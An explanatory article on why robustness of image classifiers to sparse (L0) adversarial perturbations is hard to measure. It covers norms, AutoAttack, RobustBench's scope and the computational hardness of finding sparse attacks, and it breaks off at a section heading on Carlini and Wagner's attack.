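# Measuring robustness to sparse (L0) adversarial perturbations, and why no standard benchmark exists

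## What is a sparse perturbation, and how is robustness to it measured?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, usually in a way that would not fool a person. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification.

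A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels, but it can change each of them by any amount. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs as physical examples. Most robustness research instead studies very slight changes spread over the whole image. For these, there is an agreed test, a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard that relies on it, RobustBench. No ranking of models by their robustness to sparse changes is as widely accepted.

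Nearly all the evidence on sparse changes comes from image classifiers tested on three datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). It may not carry over to other inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that for tasks with yes-or-no features, sparse changes may deserve closer study than small changes to every feature.

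### Four sizes for the same change

To a classifier, an image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. A greyscale pixel supplies one number, and a colour pixel supplies three, for its red, green and blue channels. Write x for the list and δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. The usual measures of the size of δ come from one formula, the p-norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

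With p = 1, this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates the sum, and the result is the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single value.

The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries in δ. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because 1/p has no value there. Without the outer exponent, the sum approaches this count as p shrinks towards zero, because every non-zero term |δᵢ|ᵖ tends to 1 and every zero term stays at 0. L0 is called a norm by custom, but it is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the number of non-zero entries, whereas a true norm would double.

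One way to alter a 32 × 32 colour image is to change a single pixel from black to white, which raises each of its three values from 0 to 1. Another is to raise every value in the image by 8/255, a common limit in tests of L∞ robustness (assuming this takes no value above 1).

| Measure | One pixel, black to white | Every value raised by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 1 | 1,024 |
| L0, in values | 3 | 3,072 |
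| L1 | 3 | 96.4 |
| L2 | 1.732 | 1.739 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.031 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but L∞ and L0 rank them in opposite orders. The white pixel exceeds an L∞ limit of 8/255 by a factor of about 32, while the uniform shift exceeds a limit of 20 changed pixels by a factor of about 51. So a test that covers every perturbation within an L∞ limit of 8/255 does not include the white pixel. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that resists dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones.

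An L0 limit restricts how many pixels an attacker can change but not how the attacker changes them, so a perturbation that is small in the L0 sense can still be easy to see. Carlini and Wagner found their L0 examples on MNIST visually noticeable, while almost all of their L2 examples looked just like the originals.

### Pixels or values?

Researchers interpret "at most k changes" as a limit on either pixels or individual channel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels with three channel values each, or 3,072 values in total. In a pixel count, an altered pixel is one change, however many of its channels change. In a feature count, each altered channel value is a separate change.

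Carlini and Wagner count pixels because they see no meaningful threat in an attacker who can change one colour channel of a pixel but not another. They made an exception only to compare their method fairly with JSMA, an earlier attack whose inventors counted a pixel with three altered channels as three changes. Zhong and Liu also count pixels. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) let their attack alter each of the 3,072 values independently and count each altered value as one change.

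Twenty changed pixels can therefore mean up to 60 changed values. An attacker with 20 pixels can do everything that an attacker with 20 values can do, and an attacker with 60 values can do everything that an attacker with 20 pixels can do, and can also scatter the changes over 60 different pixels. Any comparison between published results has to settle the unit before the numbers mean anything. (On MNIST the problem disappears, since a grey pixel has only one value.)

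The size of the image matters too, since 20 pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, while 50 pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. In the sparse case, the attacker normally wants any wrong label. The attacker may change at most k pixels (or values), where k is the budget, and may set each changed value anywhere between 0 and 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) stresses that even one permitted pixel change is therefore not a small step.

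Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model. In practice this means access to its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a slight change to each input value would push the model towards an error. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be probabilities for every class or just the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should plan for white-box attackers, following the old security principle that the workings of a defence will not stay secret.

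Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at budget k is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack finds a misclassified version within the budget.

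If the model already misclassifies an image, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a successful attack with zero changes, so robust accuracy is exactly one minus the success rate. Many papers instead count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a different success rate for the same attack on the same model.

### Two problems and one curve

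Attacks come in two families. A fixed-budget attack takes k as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's prediction moves away from y. The attack uses the loss because a search can't tell from a right-or-wrong result which changes bring the model closer to an error. It can stop as soon as the predicted label changes.

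A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and looks for the fewest changes that cause it:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

where f(x + δ) is the label that the model returns. Write δ*(x) for a solution to this minimum-norm problem. An attacker with budget k can fool the model on x exactly when ‖δ*(x)‖₀ is at most k. This gives robust accuracy at every budget at once:

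ρ(k) = the share of test images with ‖δ*(x)‖₀ > k

Suppose a test set has five images, and the fewest pixels that cause an error are 0, 3, 8, 15 and 40 (the model already gets the first image wrong). Clean accuracy is ρ(0) = 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 5 pixels, 40% at 10, 20% at 20 and 0% at 40. As the budget grows, the curve falls in steps and never rises. A perfect fixed-budget attack with k = 10 would break three of the five images, which gives the same robust accuracy of 40% and an attack success rate of 60%. If the success rate excluded the image the model already got wrong, it would be two in four, or 50%.

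A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, because robust accuracy at each k is the share of images whose distance exceeds k. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k, or a search over k for each image, as Carlini and colleagues describe. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero, their minimum-norm attack, on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist dense perturbations. The attack needed to change a median of 11 values. Robust accuracy was about 23% at a budget of 24 values and under 5% at 50.

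Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading. A second model that takes a minimum of 6 changed pixels to fool on each of the five images would score 100% at a budget of 5, beating the model above, but zero at a budget of 10. Scionis and colleagues found that this is a practical problem with dense perturbations: when they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. There is no obvious reason to expect rankings to be more stable under sparse budgets, so a benchmark that reports only one value of k needs a justification for that value.

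### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The two problems above generally can't be solved exactly for neural networks of useful size. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking every permitted perturbation is intractable, so researchers run an attack and accept its result.

If the attack finds a misclassified image within the budget, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that image. If it finds nothing, there may be no such image, or the search may have missed it. Any successful perturbation that an attack returns is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve. In the five-image example, a weak attack might need 25 pixels where 8 would do. Measured robust accuracy at a budget of 10 would then be 60% instead of 40%, making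 the same model look safer.

If an image counts as broken when any one attack breaks it, each added attack either lowers the robustness estimate, bringing it closer to the true value, or leaves it unchanged. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget fools the model.

Defensive distillation shows how large the gap can get. This defence trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. In its original evaluation, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, and all three succeeded on every image. With randomly chosen target labels, their L0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels on the defended MNIST model and 16 on an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15 and 13.

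Faulty attack code can make a model look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack can. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared two library versions of one attack, APGD, on CIFAR-10. It scored each version by how close it came to the best perturbations found by any attack tested. One version scored 90.9% and the other 26%, so a model tested with the second would have appeared more robust.

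The early attacks on distillation failed because training had made the network's raw outputs more than 80 times larger. This pushed the final probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients several of the attacks relied on rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic.

This is an instance of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the model's gradients do not point usefully towards them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. A standard check is to run an attack that does not use gradients. Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of masking when such an attack outperforms white-box attacks, which should do better because they have more information.

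Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. At each step, an attack perturbs a batch of images, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Zhong and Liu write this as minimising, over the model's parameters, the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. The model may end up resisting only the attack it trained on, for instance by masking its gradients, so Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with that attack alone, even if it was the strongest one known when training began.

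## What do the standard benchmarks cover, and why is L0 missing?

Someone who trains a model to resist L∞ perturbations can find out within a day or two how it compares with other models. This is possible because researchers agree on a threat model and a budget, and because they trust an attack that needs no tuning for each new model. They also share a public collection of models and a maintained leaderboard that ranks them under the same test. AutoAttack and RobustBench provide all of this for L∞ and L2, but only some of it exists for L0.

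### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had broken so many published defences that it was hard to tell which of the new ones worked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put much of the blame on the way researchers used a single attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats two operations. It takes a step that should raise the loss, then moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget:

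xᵢ₊₁ = P(xᵢ + η · s(gᵢ))

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at the current image, s turns it into a step direction (for L∞, the sign of each entry), η is the step size, and P moves the result back into the budget. If η is badly chosen or the gradient vanishes, the attack can fail without any sign of error, which makes the model look robust.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every model. The first, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget, to search widely. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found. It uses the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

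The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss. Suppose a model's raw scores are 10 for the correct class, 8 for the runner-up and 5 for the third class. If its designer multiplies every score by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, much as gradients did under defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

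DLR = −(score of correct class − best score among the others) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example this is −2/5 = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 (−200/500) after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which tries to push the image into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. The four attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

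Croce and Hein's results for one model show why a single attack is not enough to measure robustness. The model's creators had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB failed on every image the model classified correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.3%. APGD-CE cut accuracy to 40.0%, the DLR attack to 32.3% and Square Attack to 20.4%. The ensemble cut it further, to 18.5%, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

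Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but they do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

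### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around this test. It ranks models separately for L∞ perturbations, L2 perturbations and common corruptions such as fog and blur. The corruption rankings use a model's average accuracy over several kinds and severities of corruption, with no attacker involved. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. These values come from earlier work, which chose them so that every image within the budget should keep its true label.

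*RobustBench* covers L∞ more thoroughly than L2. In May 2026, the page for its code package, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain, listed 75 defended CIFAR-10 models for L∞ and 20 for L2, but no L2 models for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 models had a robust accuracy of 73.7% for L∞ and 85.0% for L2, while an undefended model scored zero on both.

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence. The first is a model whose output has zero gradient with respect to its input, for example because it rounds the input to a few coarse levels. Gradient attacks don't work on such a model, and attacks that don't use gradients are generally weaker. The second is a model with random components. Its gradients are noisy, and its label for the same image can change from run to run, so the definition of robust accuracy needs adjusting. The third is a model that solves an optimisation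 problem each time it classifies an image, so its gradients take a lot of computation or can't be computed at all.

According to Croce and colleagues, defences like these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. No standard test evaluates them reliably, so an expert has to design an attack for each one, called an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions could bias research, but they preferred a narrower leaderboard to one with badly inflated scores. They say they will lift the exclusions when reliable tests appear.

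The leaderboard still accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit an evaluation that finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, and a separate column shows the lowest known figure. The software also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, a drop that is a sign of gradient masking. The idea for this warning came from the model above that scored 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on it with 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell to 7.4%.

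Running a robustness leaderboard costs little. Croce and colleagues paid two dollars a month for storage and ran the tests on their own research groups' machines. In four example evaluations, AutoAttack took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor, and changing the random seed changed the results by at most a few hundredths of a point. An L0 leaderboard might need more computation, but money is probably not the reason none exists.

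### L1 got an attack but no leaderboard

Of the norms AutoAttack covers, L1 is the closest to L0. An L1 budget limits the total change, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few large changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that existing PGD attacks for this norm wasted part of their budget, and then extended AutoAttack to L1.

The older attacks wasted budget because they applied the limits on pixel values only after the L1 limit. For example, if two input values start at 0 and the L1 budget is 1.5, a gradient step might move them to 3 and 1. The older attacks first found the nearest point within the L1 budget, (1.5, 0), and then reduced any value above 1 to 1. This left (1, 0), which uses only 1 of the 1.5 units. Croce and Hein's method finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits, (1, 0.5), which uses the whole budget.

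Croce and Hein also changed how many values the attack alters in each step. It starts with a fifth of them and alters fewer as the search goes on. For the first 60% of its steps, it searches within a larger budget, first three times and then twice the real one, because good starting points are easier to find there. FAB already had an L1 version, but they adapted Square Attack by enlarging each random change threefold before bringing it back within the limits, which made the changes sparser and the attack stronger.

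Croce and Hein tested the new ensemble on 12 CIFAR-10 models at an L1 budget of 12. On eight of them, it matched or beat the combined result of five rival attacks, using less than half their computation. On the other four, it was at most 0.7 points worse. One model whose creators had reported a robust accuracy of 59.6% scored 7.6%. The accuracy of a model trained to resist L∞ perturbations dropped from 88.7% on clean images to 4.9% under attack, while a model that Croce and Hein trained specifically for L1 kept 60.3%.

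The L1 test also partly measures L0 robustness. No value can change by more than 1, so any perturbation that alters at most 12 values fits within an L1 budget of 12. A perfect L1 attack at that budget would cover every perturbation of up to four pixels, with three color values each. It would not cover every 20-pixel perturbation, since those can have an L1 norm of up to 60.

Croce and Hein (2020) have offered an L1 version of *AutoAttack* in its code repository since March 2021, but no L1 leaderboard followed. The repository's tables rank models only for L∞ and L2, and they now direct readers to RobustBench, whose code still had no L1 option in May 2026.

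| | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual CIFAR-10 budget | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | None agreed |
| Attack that needs no tuning | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack (L1 version, 2021) | Sparse-AutoAttack (proposed in 2024) |
| Defended CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench | 75 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| RobustBench leaderboard | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Why L0 is missing

Croce and colleagues say they started RobustBench with L∞ and L2 because these are the most studied settings. The RobustBench website gave the same reason in 2025. They named sparse perturbations, including L0, L1 and adversarial patches, as candidates for future leaderboards, on the condition that the threat model "become widely accepted in the community".

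Any further explanation is an inference. L0 probably had no trusted attack in 2020, and finding the worst sparse perturbation is a hard search problem. This may be part of why L0 has no standard benchmark, but it can't be the only reason, because L1 has had a tested version of AutoAttack for more than five years and still has no leaderboard. Sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble that Zhong and Liu proposed for L0, may therefore not be enough to produce a leaderboard either.

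I think a shortage of suitable models better explains why L0 is missing, and RobustBench's rules support this. Croce and colleagues match each leaderboard to the threat model that its entries were trained for, and they criticize an earlier benchmark for testing models against a different one. So an L0 leaderboard can't reuse the 75 models from the L∞ leaderboard. It needs models trained for L0, which are hard to produce. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied L0 adversarial training that uses a one-step attack to reduce computation. They found it especially prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the training attack but stays weak against stronger ones. They traced the problem to the attack choosing poor locations for its changes, and found that existing remedies for other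 norms did not properly fix it.

Models trained for L1 robustness were also scarce. When Croce and Hein extended AutoAttack to L1, they knew of no earlier work that had trained models for L1 robustness alone, and earlier attempts to use L1 attacks in training had gone badly.

Starting with the most studied setting is also somewhat circular, because a leaderboard attracts more work to that setting by giving researchers a target, rivals and models to download. Croce and colleagues report that other researchers were already citing their rankings as the state of the art and testing new attacks on their models. L0 has to become widely accepted without that help. The original choice was still reasonable, since a leaderboard with three entries would have been of little use. But because of this circularity, the lack of an L0 leaderboard is weak evidence that L0 is unimportant.

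RobustBench (2020) has also slowed down. As of September 2025, its code repository had last changed in March 2025, and the latest packaged release came out in April 2025. In May 2026, the newest models on the package page dated from 2024. The software accepted only L∞, L2 and corruptions, although the page still invited proposals for other threat models. The absence of an L0 leaderboard in recent years may therefore be due as much to limited maintenance as to any judgement about L0. No other group seems to have established an L0 leaderboard in 2026 either, though a small or very new one could easily have gone unnoticed. AttackBench ranks attacks rather than models, so it does not fill the gap.

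### Is L0 worth measuring?

The basic argument for L0 is that changing a few pixels should not alter what an image shows. A person can still recognize a frog in a photograph with 20 bright dots on it. Croce and Hein make the same argument for L1, whose perturbations leave most of the image effectively unmodified. It applies even more directly to L0, where all but k pixels are unchanged.

Dead pixels are a natural example of a sparse perturbation, since a faulty sensor or screen produces large errors in a few places. But dead pixels occur at random locations, while an L0 attacker picks the worst ones. A model that resists every change to k pixels is therefore safe against k dead pixels, but a model that fails this test might still cope with nearly every pattern of dead pixels that occurs in practice. An average over random patterns, much like RobustBench's corruption scores, would be more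 informative about robustness to dead pixels.

Stickers fit less well, because a sticker that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image covers about 500 pixels, ten times the 50-pixel budget mentioned earlier for ImageNet. Its pixels must also be next to each other, whereas an L0 attacker can change pixels anywhere. A small L0 budget therefore excludes most stickers and includes many changes that no sticker could make. Tests with adversarial patches, which confine the changes to one region, represent stickers better. Zhong and Liu's attack handles structured perturbations of this sort as well as scattered ones.

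I find the case for L0 most convincing outside images. If a fraudster can falsify any three of the 40 transaction fields that a fraud detector reads, a budget of k = 3 describes what the attacker can do, whether or not the changes look small. In practice, a fraudster may find it easy to change a delivery address but impossible to change the age of an account, and the false values have to be plausible, so a plain L0 budget would need extra constraints. The bigger difficulty is that researchers have tested sparse attacks almost entirely on images, so there is little evidence for the setting where L0 makes the most sense.

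Sparse perturbations are often visible, as Carlini and Wagner's L0 examples on MNIST were, and this is the usual objection to L0. The objection matters if adversarial examples have to escape notice. But RobustBench bases its budgets on a different requirement, that the true label should stay the same, and its corruption leaderboards include clearly visible damage. Visibility also protects a system only if someone checks its inputs, and many classifiers run without supervision.

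The objection is stronger when k is large relative to the image size. On a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, a dozen white pixels might close the top of a 4 so that a person would read it as a 9, and a classifier would not be wrong to change its answer too. An L0 benchmark would need a budget for each dataset that is small enough to rule out such cases, and someone would have to check this with human viewers.

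Another objection is that it's unclear what kind of attacker an L0 limit describes. Croce and colleagues say that norm-bounded attacks can be realistic when someone can submit an image file directly, but that attacks in the physical world differ considerably from them. Someone who can submit a file can usually change every pixel as easily as one, so there is no obvious reason they would be limited to 20 pixels. The same objection applies to L∞, because nothing forces an attacker to keep each change below 8/255. Croce and colleagues defend norm-bounded robustness partly on other grounds, such as its benefits for transfer learning (reusing a trained model on a new task) and for interpreting what models have learned. To extend that defence to L0, someone would have to show that training against sparse changes brings similar benefits.

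## Why is the worst sparse perturbation hard to find?

A sparse attacker has to choose which k pixels to change, a set called the support, and what new values to give them. Once the attacker has fixed the support, the remaining problem looks much like an L∞ attack, as Zhong and Liu point out, because each value only has to stay between 0 and 1. Gradient methods handle this kind of limit fairly well, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing the support.

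In a CIFAR-10 image, there are 1,024 ways to choose one pixel to perturb, 523,776 ways to choose two, about 178 million ways to choose three and about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20. A computer that checked a billion sets of 20 pixels every second would need more than 10²⁵ years, not counting the time to find the best pixel values for each set. If the budget counts channel values instead of pixels, there are about 2 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 of the 3,072. In a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels.

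For some classifiers, an attacker can find the best of those 10⁴¹ supports by sorting a list, so the number of options alone does not make the problem hard. The problem is hard for neural networks because the usual shortcuts don't work on them.

### No smooth path and no useful slope

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. L2 and L∞ budgets are convex, but an L0 budget is not. With two inputs and k = 1, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one input, so both are within the budget. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), changes both inputs and is outside it.

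The perturbations allowed by an L0 budget form a collection of flat pieces, one for each set of k pixels that can be changed. An attack can move smoothly within a piece. But to swap one pixel for another without exceeding the budget, it has to fully undo the old change before starting the new one, and the loss often falls on the way. PGD can step outside the budget and then keep only the k largest changes, which is easy to compute. But a small step rarely alters which changes are largest, and Zhong and Liu report that PGD₀, a version of PGD built this way, tends to get stuck. The loss is also uneven enough during training that, according to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), fast training methods need to smooth it.

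Minimum-norm attacks also try to reduce the L0 norm itself, which has no useful gradient. For each entry of δ, the slope of the norm is zero everywhere except at zero, where the norm jumps and has no slope. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the norm the same, so the gradient doesn't reflect that shrinking it to 0 would save a pixel. The L1 norm has a slope of 1 or −1 at every non-zero value, so minimising it always pushes entries towards zero. To get a usable gradient, σ-zero replaces the L0 norm with a smooth approximation.

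### What the hardness proofs cover

Papers on sparse attacks often call the problem NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, in which case every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so particular cases can still be easy.

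Cinà and colleagues cite Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997), *Adaptive greedy approximations*, for the claim that minimising the L0 norm is NP-hard. That result is about signals, not classifiers. The task is to reproduce a target signal as well as possible using a limited number of building blocks from a "redundant dictionary", a collection that offers many ways to make the same signal. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) had already called this problem NP-hard in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*.

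Choosing blocks resembles choosing pixels, but the blocks have to satisfy many equations to match the target at many points at once, while an attacker only needs to push one wrong class's score above the correct one. With a linear classifier, that is a single inequality, and the smallest set of changes that satisfies it is easy to find. So the signal result does not show that attacking a classifier is hard.

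*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves a closer result, about deciding whether flipping at most k yes-or-no inputs can change a model's output. An algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for decision trees and linear classifiers. For networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed set of flips is quick to check.

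The proof uses vertex cover, which on a road map is the problem of deciding whether there are k towns such that every road has at least one of them at an end. A small network can encode this problem with one input per town, all starting at 0, and one hidden unit per road. The unit for the road between towns u and v computes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), and the network changes its label only when every hidden unit outputs zero. An attacker can then succeed with k changes exactly when k towns cover all the roads. This also holds when inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, because two unchanged inputs still add up to 0. Since vertex cover is NP-hard, finding sparse attacks on neural networks is also NP-hard in the worst case, even with one hidden layer.

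Barceló and colleagues also studied the case where k is small compared with the number of inputs, as it is in most sparse attacks. They proved that, if the weights have limited precision and a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, the question is strictly harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer networks.

All of this applies to the other norms too. Zhong and Liu cite a proof that finding the worst perturbation is at least NP-complete for norm-bounded attacks in general, yet AutoAttack gives useful results for L∞. NP-hardness explains why no attack can be guaranteed to find the worst perturbation on every network, but not why sparse attacks have been less reliable in practice. Small cases help show why.

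### A linear classifier is easy to attack

Suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and gives the correct label as long as the score is positive. The most damaging change to input i is to set it to 0 if wᵢ is positive, which lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, or to 1 if wᵢ is negative, which lowers the score by |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). These drops add up, so the best attack that changes at most k inputs changes the k inputs with the largest drops.

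Here is an example with five inputs and b = 3.1, which gives a score of 3.3:

| Input | Weight | Current value | Worst new value | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| C | −2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D | −4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| E | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Changing B lowers the score to 0.6, and changing C as well lowers it to −1.0. No single change is enough, so the smallest successful attack changes two inputs. Barceló and colleagues use the same ranking for yes-or-no inputs. If the budget counts colour pixels, the attacker adds up the drops from each pixel's three channels before ranking the pixels. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class, using the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score.

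The L0 budget is as non-convex here as for a neural network, and there are as many supports. The problem is still easy because the effect of each change does not depend on the others.

Even in this case, the gradient alone is a poor guide to which inputs to change. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, and the largest weights belong to A and D. Changing those two lowers the score by only 0.9, because both are already close to the value the attacker wants. An attacker has to consider how far each input can move as well as the size of its gradient.

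### Two changes that work only together

Neural networks are not linear, and the effect of one change can depend on another. Consider a classifier with four inputs, all starting at 0, and the score

s = 1 − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.4x₃ − 0.3x₄

As before, the label is correct as long as s is positive. With k = 2, an attack that picks one input at a time first tries each on its own. Setting only x₁ or only x₂ to 1 doesn't change the score, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is then 0. Setting x₃ to 1 lowers the score to 0.6, so the attack picks x₃. It then picks x₄, which lowers the score to 0.3. The attack has now made both of its allowed changes, and the label is still correct. Changing x₁ and x₂ together would have lowered the score to −1.

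The gradient doesn't help either, since it is zero for both x₁ and x₂ at the starting point. An attacker could test all six pairs here, but a CIFAR-10 image has more than half a million. A network may also be vulnerable to groups of three or more pixels that work only when changed together.

A gradient describes what happens when an input changes very slightly, whereas a sparse attack may move a pixel all the way from black to white. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give a simple example. They trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, so that its output should be near 1 only when both inputs are. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifted the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input was near 0, the slope was small. Someone who measured the gradient at (1, 0) would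 conclude that the second input hardly matters, although setting it to 1 flips the output. (For AND that flip is the right answer, so this is a lesson about gradients and not an adversarial example.)

This problem affects dense attacks less. If the loss varies smoothly with a pixel value, the error of a straight-line estimate grows roughly with the square of the change. A black-to-white change is about 32 times the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10, so the error can be about 1,000 times larger. An L∞ attack also adds up small gains from thousands of values, so it can probably still succeed if it gets many of them wrong, while a sparse attack that changes 20 pixels has to get nearly all 20 right.

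### JSMA adds pixels

JSMA, an attack by Papernot and colleagues, was an early attempt to find sparse perturbations with gradients. The attacker chooses a target class, and JSMA computes how each pixel affects the score of every class. It looks for pixels that would raise the target's score and lower the total of the other scores, and ranks them by the product of the two effects. In the main version, it sets the top-ranked pixels to full brightness, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the model predicts the target class or the budget runs out.

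Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA chooses pixels in pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes, and another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first would raise the other classes and the second would lower the target. Their combined effects are 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions.

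Even with this pairing, JSMA can miss changes that work only together, because it measures the two gradients separately and then adds them. In the four-input example, the gradients of x₁ and x₂ add up to zero. JSMA also never undoes a choice. Papernot and colleagues describe it as "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking".

On MNIST, JSMA reached the target class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts when it could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner later ran two versions of JSMA on their own MNIST model, without a strict limit on the number of pixels changed. For random target classes, the two versions changed averages of 45 and 56 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner's own attack changed an average of 16.

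Carlini and Wagner also found a flaw in how JSMA adds up a pixel's effects on the other classes. If a pixel would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15, JSMA rejects it, even though the model is very unlikely to predict that class. JSMA also scales poorly to large images, because the number of pairs it searches grows with the square of the number of inputs. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step on a 299 × 299 ImageNet image would take about 2³⁶ operations, so they could not run JSMA on ImageNet. Without the search over pairs, its success rate fell sharply.

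### Carlini and Wagner remove pixels

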